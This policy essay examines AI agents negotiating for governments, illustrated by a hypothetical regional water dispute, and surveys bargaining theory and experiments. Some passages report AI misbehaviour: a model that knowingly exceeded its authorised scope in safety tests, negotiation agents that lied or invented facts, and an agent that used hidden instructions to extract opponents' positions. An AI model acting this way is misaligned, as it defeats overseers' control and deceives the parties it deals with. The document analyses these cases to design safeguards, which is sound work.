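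The coalition must settle the mandate by a procedure that its members accept as binding. In a government, the cabinet or the party leaders could do this. UK ministers already have to agree a policy in the relevant Cabinet committee before drafters receive instructions, and the same committee could approve a negotiating mandate. A parliament would have to vote on the mandate or give the task to a committee. An AI system can tell the members that their rankings form a cycle, but it should not pick the winner, even if the law would let a parliament leave that choice to software.

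The escalation rule also works poorly for groups. Calling three party leaders together might impose a burden of 5 units instead of 1. The agent would then no longer ask about exchanging notice for price, because the expected loss from not asking is only 3. It would ask a coalition less often than a single minister, although a coalition's wishes are harder to predict. A group should therefore name one person who can answer routine questions quickly, and list the subjects on which that person must consult the others.

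### Advice or delegation

A principal with a good mandate still has to decide whether the agent should recommend moves or make them. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements in an experiment with 243 people in 81 groups of three. Each group traded coloured chips, which had a different private value for each player. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade and the other two decided privately whether to accept it.

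Every group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help available in each. The Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. The Coach commented on a move the player had already planned. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players could ignore the AI on any turn, and the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, powered all three modes. Under the four levels of autonomy, the Advisor proposed moves and the Delegate bound its principal, though only for one turn at a time.

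Zhu and colleagues measured each group's joint surplus as a share of the group's maximum possible surplus. Joint surplus is the total benefit of the group's trades to all three players minus their total cost. They compared the results with an earlier experiment in which 72 groups played without AI and achieved an average share of 0.537.

| Mode | Change in group score from the human baseline | p-value after correction | People who preferred it |
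|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 1.00 | 107 |
| Coach | +0.026 | 1.00 | 37 |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.10 | 47 |

The remaining 52 people preferred to have no AI.

The evidence for the Delegate's apparently substantial gain is weaker than the headline result suggests. Before correction, the p-value was 0.033, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about three times in a hundred if the Delegate had no effect. But Zhu and colleagues compared three modes with the baseline, which made a chance result more likely. Their correction in effect multiplies the smallest p-value by three, raising it to 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. The evidence of a gain for individual players was weaker still. The baseline also came from an earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in something other than the AI, although the recruitment, pay rates and rules were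 the same.

The Delegate may have helped even people who did not use it. In games where it was available, players who made all their own proposals scored 0.218, compared with 0.179 for individuals in the baseline, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.16). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate proposed larger and less even trades that left both sides better off, whereas people with an Advisor often changed such proposals before sending them. This seems plausible, but one might then expect players to gain more when their opponents used AI for more proposals, and they did not. The players who declined to use the Delegate may also have been better at the game.

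People clearly preferred the Advisor, often because they wanted to stay in control. Zhu and colleagues call this a misalignment between preference and performance. That may be true for chips, but every player knew exactly what each chip was worth, so there was no interview, weighting of issues or reservation value to get wrong. A person who edits an agent's offers will mostly make them worse if the mandate is perfect, but if it leaves out the orchards, the minister's edits may be the only way to get them into the deal. The experiment therefore gives lawmakers little reason to move from an Advisor to a Delegate, even if the gain is real.

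### Limits that the agent cannot change

Suppose Lowland does let its agent send offers within limits. If Lowland writes the limits into the agent's instructions, the same model reads each limit, decides whether it applies and takes the action. A misreading, a persuasive message from Upland or a strong push to finish the task can affect all three steps at once.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). Part of the difficulty is that developers also want agents to persist when they meet obstacles, and an agent that has learned to get round obstacles may treat a limit on its scope as another obstacle. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance persistence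 with staying in scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Clearer instructions would not always help, because a model can understand a limit and still cross it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the related model GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber-attacks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the institute found that the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, for instance because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have suspected a simulation, so the results do not show how often a model would do this in a ministry.

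The limits that matter most therefore belong in a separate, ordinary program that the agent cannot alter. Lowland's agent would have no email account and could not sign anything. It would fill in a form with the proposed release, notice period and price, and the program would check the numbers and send the form to Upland. If the release were below 70 per cent, the program would send the form to the minister instead. The program would not pass on any acceptance without her approval, even if the agent had concluded that she would agree.

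Officials can test such a program more thoroughly than they can test a model. They can submit forbidden offers directly to the program and confirm that it blocks them all. The program checks numbers, recipients and approvals well, but it can't judge meaning. If the form has a box for comments, the agent could write that Lowland "could probably live with less", and the program would send it. Lowland should remove the box or have an official read what the agent puts in it.

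The permission also needs an end date. If the coalition changes its position in July, an agent still working under limits set in June will keep making offers based on the old position. The minister should be able to cut off the agent's access immediately, without needing the agent to agree.

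## How two AI agents reach a bargain

Suppose both ministers have approved their mandates, and their agents are negotiating how much extra water Upland will release in a dry August and what Lowland will pay for it. Releases below are in millions of cubic metres, and money in millions of the national currency.

| Extra release | Cost to Upland | Benefit to Lowland | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
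| 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 30 | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| 40 | 50 | 75 | 25 |

Without a deal, Upland releases no extra water and Lowland pays nothing, so neither side gains. The payment does not affect the joint surplus, because Upland receives what Lowland pays. The joint surplus is largest at a release of 30, because increasing the release to 40 would bring Lowland another 15 but cost Upland another 25.

At a release of 30, Upland needs at least 25 to cover its cost and Lowland will pay at most 60, so both would accept any payment from 25 to 60. The regions share an interest in finding the right release, which negotiation teachers call creating value. Their interests conflict over the payment, because whatever one side gains comes from the other.

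### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing one deal out of the acceptable range: multiply the two sides' gains over having no deal, and take the deal with the largest product. For a release of 30 and a payment p, the product is

(p − 25) × (60 − p).

The product of the two sides' gains is largest at a payment of 42.5, halfway along the range, where each side gains 17.5 and the product is about 306. A payment of 32 would give gains of 7 and 28, and a product of 196. The largest possible product is 100 for a release of 20 and about 156 for a release of 40, so the rule determines the release as well as the payment.

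Nash proved that choosing the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must never choose a deal if another would help one side without hurting the other. It must treat the sides alike when their positions are alike. Its choice must not change when one side's gains are measured in different units, or when options it did not choose are removed.

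The Nash solution is a useful benchmark but an incomplete account of fairness, because it takes each side's position without a deal as given. Suppose a failure of the talks would also kill orchards worth 20 to Lowland. Lowland would then pay up to 80, and the Nash payment would rise by 10 to 52.5. Lowland would be paying more for the same water because it has more to lose if the talks fail.

### Offer by offer

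Neither agent can see the whole table. Lowland's agent opens by offering 52 for a release of 40, which would give Upland a gain of 2 and Lowland a gain of 23. Upland's agent counters with a release of 20 for 26. Because Upland's agent turned down the larger release, Lowland's agent suspects that the last part of the water is expensive to supply.

Lowland's agent therefore offers to take 30 instead of 40 if the payment drops from 52 to 32. Lowland would give up water worth 15 and save 20, while Upland would give up 20 in payment and avoid a cost of 25. Each would be better off by 5 than under the opening offer. Negotiators call this kind of exchange across issues logrolling.

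Upland's agent can accept, ask for more, or hold out and risk a breakdown, and it accepts. The regions have found the best release, but Upland gains only 7 out of 35. Its minister sees that the deal is better than no deal and better than Lowland's first offer, but she does not see that Lowland gains 28.

The opening offer was probably a major reason the agents reached poor bargains in the car sales of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, where they negotiated ten contract terms. The final price closely followed the first price mentioned and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

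The same experiments show that agents find it easier to infer what the other side wants than to use that knowledge. Some agents received a ranked summary of their opponent's priorities, and their reasoning usually reflected it accurately by the middle of the talks, but they gained little from it. When only the seller had this information, the seller's average score fell from 0.45 to 0.40 and the buyer's rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 for the walk-away point to 1 for the ideal deal. Sellers mostly used the information to please the buyer, giving up the car model or interior they preferred and getting almost nothing extra on the price. In the water talks, such an agent would work out that Upland dreads a release of 40 and drop the request without asking for 20 off the payment in return.

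Telling agents to state what they would give and what they wanted in return did not fix this. Among informed agents, the share of failed talks rose from 13 to 20 per cent, with no clear gain in efficiency. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports better results from structured protocols than from free conversation. Both findings may be right, because a protocol limits what agents can send each other, while an instruction like this one only changes how each agent prepares its offer.

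Agents also take too long to agree. In the supply-chain bargaining in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), they reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and captured 95 per cent of the possible surplus before deducting the penalty for delay. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for theoretically rational bargainers, and kept only 66 per cent of the possible surplus after the deduction. That loss depends on how heavily the experiment penalised each round. For Lowland, delay could destroy a deal's entire value, because water needed in August is worthless in September.

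### When one side has the better agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice when a weaker agent represents them. Sixty-nine employees each received a $100 budget and told the company's AI model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised and haggled in an office chat system without consulting them again.

Anthropic ran four markets in parallel, in which AI agents traded goods on behalf of employees. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The deals in one of the all-Opus markets were real. Agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

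Models were assigned at random, so keener bargainers could not have picked the better one. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and for $65 when Opus did. The price estimates are less certain than the difference in the number of deals, because the agents chose whom to trade with. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may overstate the effect if Opus found better opportunities.

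Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. The sample is too small to prove that people can't notice the difference, and an average near 4 could come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. But the people with Haiku would have found no warning in the ratings, even though they could compare results from all four markets, while Upland's minister would have only one result.

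Telling agents to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect was not statistically significant once Anthropic controlled for this. Buyers who did it did not pay less. With 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes the model, and they were trading with colleagues. Strangers with more at stake might give their agents very different instructions.

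Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied nine older models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, that haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. To measure the cost of using a weaker agent, they compared deals between two copies of a strong agent, DeepSeek-R1, with deals between DeepSeek-R1 and one of three weaker models. The weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more as buyers and received 7 to 14 per cent less as sellers.

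Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes the upper figure as a 14 per cent loss in profit. But the underlying numbers are average payments, and a seller who receives 14 per cent less for a house usually loses a much larger share of the profit. The averages also come from only 39 negotiations, with an average price of about $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate them.

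Two agents running on the same model can get unequal results. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 entrants write instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each agent negotiated with every other entrant's agent over a chair, a tenancy and a job, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but claimed less value in them, while dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal.

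The best all-round entry made its agent prepare at length before speaking. The agent had to rank its goals, set a walk-away price, consider what the other side might want, and keep all of this hidden. The agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it.

Instructions hardly mattered in Project Deal, but the two results may be compatible. The competition's entrants wrote and tested detailed instructions, while Anthropic's employees mentioned a negotiating style in an interview of less than ten minutes. Telling an agent to be tough probably helps much less than telling it how to prepare. The competition also had far more negotiations, which made an effect easier to detect.

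### People, programs and newer models

AI agents can match people's results while bargaining differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people play a chip-trading game in groups of three, then gave the same starting positions to groups of AI agents. In the version with three colours of chip, people achieved 59 per cent of the maximum surplus and GPT-4o achieved 62 per cent. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, and other copies of the same model usually accepted.

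A conventional program written for this game did best. It estimated the other players' valuations from their decisions and captured 74 to 80 per cent of the maximum across the versions of the game, although other players often rejected its proposals. Qian and colleagues never put people, language models and programs in the same group, so the experiment did not test their reasonable worry that a hard bargainer could exploit a generous model. Both language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024.

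Newer models do better in richer negotiations. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models through cases from business-school courses and collected over 25,000 transcripts. In one case about a job offer, 23 pairs of trained students averaged 87 per cent of the maximum joint surplus. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96 per cent, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80 per cent. Students also negotiated against AI agents in 144 sessions, and GPT-5 did at least as well as the students.

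The software around the model also affected the results. When Zhu, Cui and colleagues added modules that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round, Opus 4.5's score rose to 90 per cent, and GPT-5's, which had less room to improve, reached 97 per cent. A government with a weaker model could therefore close part of the gap with a stronger one by adding similar modules, without buying the stronger model.

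*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) tested a longer game in which agents trade resources, run production and bid for assets. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best when they played against copies of themselves. Most agents followed the rules, but some overvalued ships, the currency for bids, even though the rules specified what ships were worth to them. The tournament between different models had only 20 games, so its ranking is rough.

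Market conditions can also change which agent wins. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers negotiated prices and a matching procedure then paired them. Nine language models lost to the two strongest conventional programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. All the researchers are affiliated with a freight technology company. They used open models small enough to run on one workstation, so the result is weak evidence about the leading systems.

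Their finding about competition applies more widely. A program that worked for carriers and had trained only in one-to-one talks found a shipper 62 per cent of the time in a balanced market, but only 16 per cent of the time when shippers were scarce and it had to compete with rivals for them. Lowland's agent might likewise do well against Upland alone and badly once City enters the talks, so its testers should include talks with City present.

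### From goods to public bargains

These experiments are good evidence that language models can negotiate a deal, and that the better-equipped side often gets more. They are weaker evidence about lawmaking, for reasons that would still apply if the models were more capable.

In public bargaining, much of the harm falls on people who take no part in the negotiation. Suppose a release of 30 leaves City short of water in the autumn, a loss of 18, while a release of 20 does City no harm. The total surplus for all three parties is then 17 with a release of 30 and 20 with a release of 20. Excellent agents for Upland and Lowland would still choose 30, because nobody told them to count City's loss.

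Public gains are also harder to score than chips, since Lowland's ministers may refuse to trade a village's survival for any amount of money. Most of the experiments treat each deal as a one-off, but Upland and Lowland will share the river for generations. A payment of 32 that looks clever this August could cost Lowland far more when Upland discovers how the surplus was divided.

Finally, the legislature may change the bill that follows from the deal. It may keep one side's concession but remove the one the other side made in return. None of these experiments includes a legislature that can rewrite the deal.

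### Keeping the limit secret

If Upland's agent learns that Lowland would pay 60, it can ask for 59 and wait. Agents give this information away easily. In experiments by Zhu, Sun and colleagues, some buyers revealed their budgets when the seller asked, despite instructions not to unless necessary. Sellers then moved their prices towards the budget, and some buyers paid more than the retail price.

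An agent may also bargain less hard when it knows it has money to spend. Buyers with the largest budgets won much smaller discounts on the same products than buyers with tight budgets. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the agent that claimed the most value used hidden instructions to make its opponents reveal their positions.

The agent should therefore not know the reservation value. Lowland can give it a target, such as a payment of 35, and keep the limit of 60 in the separate program that checks its offers. The program would refer offers between 35 and 60 to the minister and block any above 60. This slows the negotiation somewhat, and the minister has to decide when to walk away, because the agent doesn't know the limit.

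Testers can try several hundred times to extract the agent's limit, then give the transcripts to an analyst who tries to guess it. The analyst should do no better with the full conversation than with the formal offers alone. No design can prevent the offers themselves from revealing something about the limit.

Secrecy can also prevent agreement. If Upland exaggerates its cost to 45 and Lowland claims that the water is worth only 40, the talks may collapse even though a deal would have produced a surplus of 35. Qian and colleagues point out that when the parties hold private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee both an efficient result and an incentive for everyone to be honest. A mediator who hears each side in confidence may reduce this problem but cannot eliminate it.

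### Silence and lying

An agent that declines to reveal its limit is different from one that lies by stating a false limit or inventing an engineering report to support it. Such lying is common. In *PieArena*, an AI judge found that Gemini 3 Pro lied at a rate of about 40 per cent, GPT-5.2 at 34 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 32 per cent, while xAI's models had much lower rates.

Some agents invent things that give them no advantage. In Project Deal, one agent explained a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving house. That kind of invention is harmless between colleagues, but if Upland's agent invents a dam inspection that rules out a release of 40, the ministers may repeat the claim when they present the bill to the legislature.

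An agent in lawmaking should therefore be allowed to withhold its limit but not to misstate it, and for every factual claim, it should cite a document that its principal has approved. Testers can count false claims in trial negotiations, and officials can check a sample of claims in real ones. Both sides have to follow the rule, because an honest agent may lose money to one that bluffs. But honesty need not reduce the joint surplus. When Grok-4, an xAI model, negotiated with a copy of itself, it produced significantly more joint surplus than the students did.

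### Authority to commit

In ordinary conversation, people can come away with different ideas of whether they made a deal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-4o, to read each exchange and decide whether the buyer had accepted. That is tolerable in an experiment, but in a real negotiation, Upland should not find out later that Lowland took "that could work" as a promise.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) avoids the difficulty by separating binding offers from ordinary messages. The water talks need the same separation. A formal offer should state the water release, the payment, its expiry date and who must approve it, and nothing the agents write elsewhere should change those terms. Testers can press an agent for informal promises and check that the other side's system never records one as an offer.

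The offer should also make clear that acceptance commits a minister only to support the bill, and list the terms that depend on each other. If the legislature then cuts the payment but keeps the release, Upland has an agreed reason to reopen the talks.

The agents in Project Deal closed deals without anyone's approval, but Anthropic says this is not how it thinks people should deploy agents in the real world.

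### Should the agents be equally good?

Requiring both sides to use the same model, the simplest response to unequal agents, would not be enough to make them equal. Vaccaro and colleagues' entrants all used the same model and got very different results, and in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* buyers did better than sellers even though the same model played both roles. A shared model would also give both regions the same blind spots and make them dependent on one supplier.

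Equality between the agents is easier to test by their results. A neutral body could give the two agents several hundred invented disputes and run each one twice, swapping the agents' sides so that neither benefits from an easier role. If each takes between 45 and 55 per cent of the surplus on average, they are close enough to equal. The body would have to test the agents with their full instructions and check that the regions later use the same versions. Otherwise Lowland could submit a mediocre agent for the test and send a better one to the talks.

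One objection is that governments have always had unequal negotiators, and nobody makes the side with better lawyers dismiss them. This is somewhat persuasive when two regions can both afford a leading model. It is much less so when a ministry negotiates with a small irrigation district that can't, especially if the district has no way to notice that it is losing.

Handicapping the stronger side would also waste value. Suppose two weak agents settle on a release of 20 and gain 10 each. Upland gains slightly more than the 7 it got from the unequal talks, but Lowland's gain falls from 28 to 10, so their combined gain falls by 15. Two strong agents could have gained 17.5 each. Helping the weaker party is better than holding back the stronger one, and the planning modules in *PieArena* suggest that this need not be expensive.

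A sensible rule would therefore require each side to disclose its model and version, and require the state to offer a comparable agent to any party that lacks one. The party could decline the offer. According to Stanford HAI, Jiaxin Pei, who worked on *The Automated but Risky Game*, also favours more openness about firms' use of AI, possibly through regulation.

Upland's minister needs one more protection, because her agent could pass every test and still do badly in the actual negotiation. Before she approves a deal, an independent analyst should use crop prices and other public data to estimate what the deal is worth to Lowland. Even a rough estimate of 60 would show her that she is about to accept 7 out of a possible 35. If Lowland's orchards are dying, equally good agents may still settle at 52.5, and the ministers will have to decide whether Upland should take that much.

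## Coordinating many parties through an AI mediator

City now joins the talks. Suppose it draws its water from below Upland's dam, so it gains from an August release, whereas in the earlier example it lost, and this gain changes which deal is best.

| Extra release | Cost to Upland | Benefit to Lowland | Benefit to City | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 30 | 25 | 60 | 10 | 45 |
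| 40 | 50 | 75 | 30 | 55 |

Without City, Upland and Lowland would agree on a release of 30. They would gain 17.5 each if they split their surplus equally, and City would gain 10 without paying. A release of 40 would raise the total gain for all three by 10, but the increase would cost Upland more than it is worth to Lowland, so City has to pay part of it. If Lowland pays 55 and City pays 15, Upland and Lowland gain 20 each and City gains 15, so all three do better than under the two-party deal.

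The parties could look for this deal by exchanging offers in pairs. Three parties make three pairs, but ten make 45, and a concession in one conversation can upset a bargain in another. A mediator is a neutral person or system that hears all the parties and proposes terms. With ten parties, it would need only ten conversations, one with each.

### From private talks to a proposal

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI, has sketched two tools. The first, "fast facilitation", would show where a group agrees and disagrees, and look for decisions everyone could accept. The second, automated negotiation, would give each party its own agent, and a trusted neutral system would help the agents find a bargain. A mediator for the water talks could combine the two.

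The mediator would start by talking to each party in private. City might explain that a release of 40 would let it switch off an expensive pumping station, which is why its benefit jumps from 10 to 30. City would rather not tell Upland this. The mediator would use these conversations to work out where the parties disagree. All three want a larger release at the right price, but Lowland and City each assumed that the other would pay for it.

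The mediator then proposes a release of 40, with payments of 55 and 15. City objects that it can't pay 15 before its new financial year, and Upland wants two weeks' notice. The mediator adds the notice, splits City's payment into two instalments and sends the revised proposal to everyone. The process ends when all the parties accept or when the mediator reports that it can't find terms they would all accept. It stays at the proposing level because it never decides for the parties.

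The mediator must keep City's benefit secret, but its proposal can reveal it. If everyone knows that City pays half its benefit, Upland can infer from a payment of 15 that the benefit is 30. Testers can run the same talks twice, changing only City's benefit, and check whether the mediator's messages to the other parties differ in anything except the proposed terms. Before City discloses anything, it should learn how much the payment rule will reveal.

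Sometimes the parties only need to make the same choice. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give the example of two parties whose agents can negotiate in free-form language or in a structured format. If both use free-form language, the first party gains 5 and the second gains 3. If both use the structured format, the first gains 3 and the second gains 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. A mediator can toss a coin to pick a format and recommend it to both. Each then gains 4 on average, and neither can do better by ignoring the recommendation if the other follows it.

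### Why City might understate its benefit

Suppose City pays half the benefit it reports, and Upland and Lowland divide the rest of the surplus equally. If City reports 22 instead of 30, it pays 11 and saves 4. The mediator now calculates a surplus of 47 for a release of 40, which is still higher than the 45 for a release of 30. City therefore gets the same water for less, and the other two lose 2 each.

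If City reports 19, the mediator calculates a surplus of 44 and chooses 30 instead. Joint surplus falls by 10. City pays 5 for a benefit of 10, so it gains 5 instead of the 15 it would have gained by reporting honestly.

City can't tell exactly which report would change the release from 40 to 30, because that depends on what the others told the mediator in confidence. By reporting 22, City would save 4 if the release stayed at 40 but lose 10 if it fell to 30. Reporting 22 is therefore worthwhile if City thinks the chance of a fall is below about 29 per cent.

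Upland has a similar reason to overstate its cost. If it claims 55 instead of 50 while City reports 30, the mediator still chooses 40. But if City reports 22, the calculated surplus drops to 42 and the mediator no longer chooses the larger release. Either exaggeration alone would have left the release unchanged.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism does remove City's reason to lie, by charging City for the loss its presence causes the other two. Without City, they would choose 30 and have a combined surplus of 35. At 40, their combined surplus is only 25 before City pays anything. City therefore pays 10 whether it reports 22 or 30, and if it reports less than 20, it only loses a release it wants.

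The rule runs a deficit when the mediator applies it to everyone. Lowland pays 20 because Upland and City would make no deal without it, and at 40 they lose 20 between them. Upland must receive 105, the whole value of the release to the other two, because without Upland there is no water. The mediator collects 30 and pays out 105, so somebody outside the talks has to add 75.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

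In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule can avoid this kind of difficulty. In their theorem, one seller and one buyer negotiate over a single item. Each knows only its own value for it, the two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Both care only about their expected gain in money. Under these assumptions, no procedure can at once complete every worthwhile trade and no others, give both sides a reason to be honest, leave neither expecting to lose by taking part, and run without outside money.

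The theorem covers every possible procedure, so a more intelligent mediator can't avoid it. Any procedure that meets the other conditions will miss some worthwhile trades, though individual negotiations can still succeed. The theorem doesn't apply directly to three parties choosing among three releases. For goods that many people share, such as water that helps everyone downstream, related results are if anything more pessimistic, because each beneficiary hopes that the others will pay.

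A mediator can still help a lot by changing the situation so that the assumptions no longer hold. For example, City's benefit is private only until someone checks its pumping bills. If the mediator can inspect them and confirm that the benefit is at least 25, City can save no more than 2.5 by understating it, and its report can't change the choice to 30 if the others are honest.

The mediator could instead offer City the larger release at a fixed price of 15, so that City's report no longer affects what it pays. But if City's true benefit were 22, it would refuse, because it would gain 7 by paying and 10 by taking the smaller release for free. The parties would then lose a deal that was still worth making. Alternatively, the national government could pay the subsidy of 75, although it might be unwilling to spend more than the whole surplus of 55 to get honest figures.

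Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest that mediators could influence which agents the parties choose before the bargaining starts. In their invented example, both sides of a contract negotiation have reasons to use cheap models, and one has a reason to add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its position. The total gain is 7.80. If a platform bans the tool, the total rises to 8.47, but the side that would have used it gets 3.85 instead of 3.90 and so has a reason to object.

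### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on AI mediation. The experiment tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants were asked to agree on statements of opinion, with no money or other resources at stake.

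Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in an election and kept the best statements. The participants then ranked those themselves, criticised the winner and ranked a new set of drafts that took this feedback into account. A round took about 15 minutes.

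To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and had one member of each act as mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators received training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, and their sessions had no round of criticism. The comparison therefore tests only the writing of a joint statement from a set of opinions, which is just part of a mediator's job.

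The criticisms improved the statements. Participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. In a further test, they still ranked statements that used their criticisms above ones from a system that had not seen them, so they weren't simply rewarding their own effort.

Groups also became less divided. The majority's lead over the minority on a question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read one another's opinions showed no such change. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may be due more to private mediation in general than to the AI.

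Minorities made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues repeated the procedure in three weekly sessions with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Agreement rose by a similar amount, and there was some evidence that opinion moved in a common direction on five of the nine questions, though not on Brexit. This was a useful check, but the same team ran it, and nobody else seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators.

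### Criticism and a public trial

Some critics doubt that AI mediators should maximise agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. This matters for a water treaty because ministers who have never spoken to each other may find it harder to repair the deal in a bad drought.

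The machine also doesn't check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine gives participants no information and looks for common ground on the assumption that they are already informed. If all three regions rely on the same wrong rainfall forecast, such a mediator would build that forecast into its proposal.

Some people may not take part if the mediator is an AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study did not show them what an AI mediator produces, so experience with one might change their minds.

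*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest thing to a field trial, a public website where AI agents interview their users and then deliberate for them, often while the users are away. The site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic did, and in one deliberation 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the model's views can displace the user's.

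Users could correct their agents at any time, yet only 8 of 91 had revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may never have checked. A mediator for lawmaking should therefore require each principal to confirm its position before the mediator relies on it.

Simulations give mixed results too. *ProMediate* (2025) tested AI mediators in negotiations among several parties over several issues. It found that socially skilled mediators could improve the discussion but did not always increase consensus.

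### Agreeing on a statement and agreeing on terms

Upland, Lowland and City could all endorse the statement "Upland should release more water in dry years, and those who benefit should contribute fairly" without committing themselves to anything. They would disagree again as soon as someone asked how much water and how much money.

Low and colleagues found signs of this problem when they compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Two AI judges scored the statements on how easily a policymaker could act on them, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The judges gave the site's own method, which was the most representative, only 2.2 and 1.5. They gave a prompt that asked for specifics 3.9 and 2.9. One judge rated the specific statements much less representative, but the other rated them almost as representative, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

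People can also accept terms they dislike. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), simulated parties who tended to give way scored 75.5 for consensus but only 53.35 for satisfaction. A minister who gives way like this may accept the mediator's terms and later let her party vote against the bill.

The Habermas Machine's developers do not claim that it can settle such terms. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe its outputs as proposals that participants may reject, not as binding policy. More speculatively, they suggest that AI could help political parties negotiate the wording of legislation, perhaps with existing methods used for the high-stakes details. They acknowledge that the system assumes people give sincere opinions, and that nobody knows whether people would take part in good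 faith when the political stakes are real.

A mediator in lawmaking should therefore keep approval of a statement separate from acceptance of terms, just as two-party talks need to keep binding offers separate from ordinary messages. The terms should specify who must do what, by when, and what happens if they don't.

### Keeping the deal

Even under precise terms, Upland has an incentive to stop at a release of 30 if Lowland and City pay the full 70 in advance, because stopping there saves it 25. If they instead hold back 30 until a gauge shows that the full 40 has passed the dam, stopping early saves Upland 25 but costs it 30. The gauge should belong to a body that none of the three controls, and all three should receive its readings.

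Software may also make new kinds of promise possible. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, considers agents that can commit in advance to a bargaining procedure and let the other side verify it. Such a commitment can be conditional, so an agent can still respond to what the other side does. But agents can also lock in incompatible demands. Suppose Upland and Lowland each commit to gaining at least 25, and City to gaining at least 10. Their demands add up to 60 but the surplus is 55, so the talks fail, although many deals would have helped everyone.

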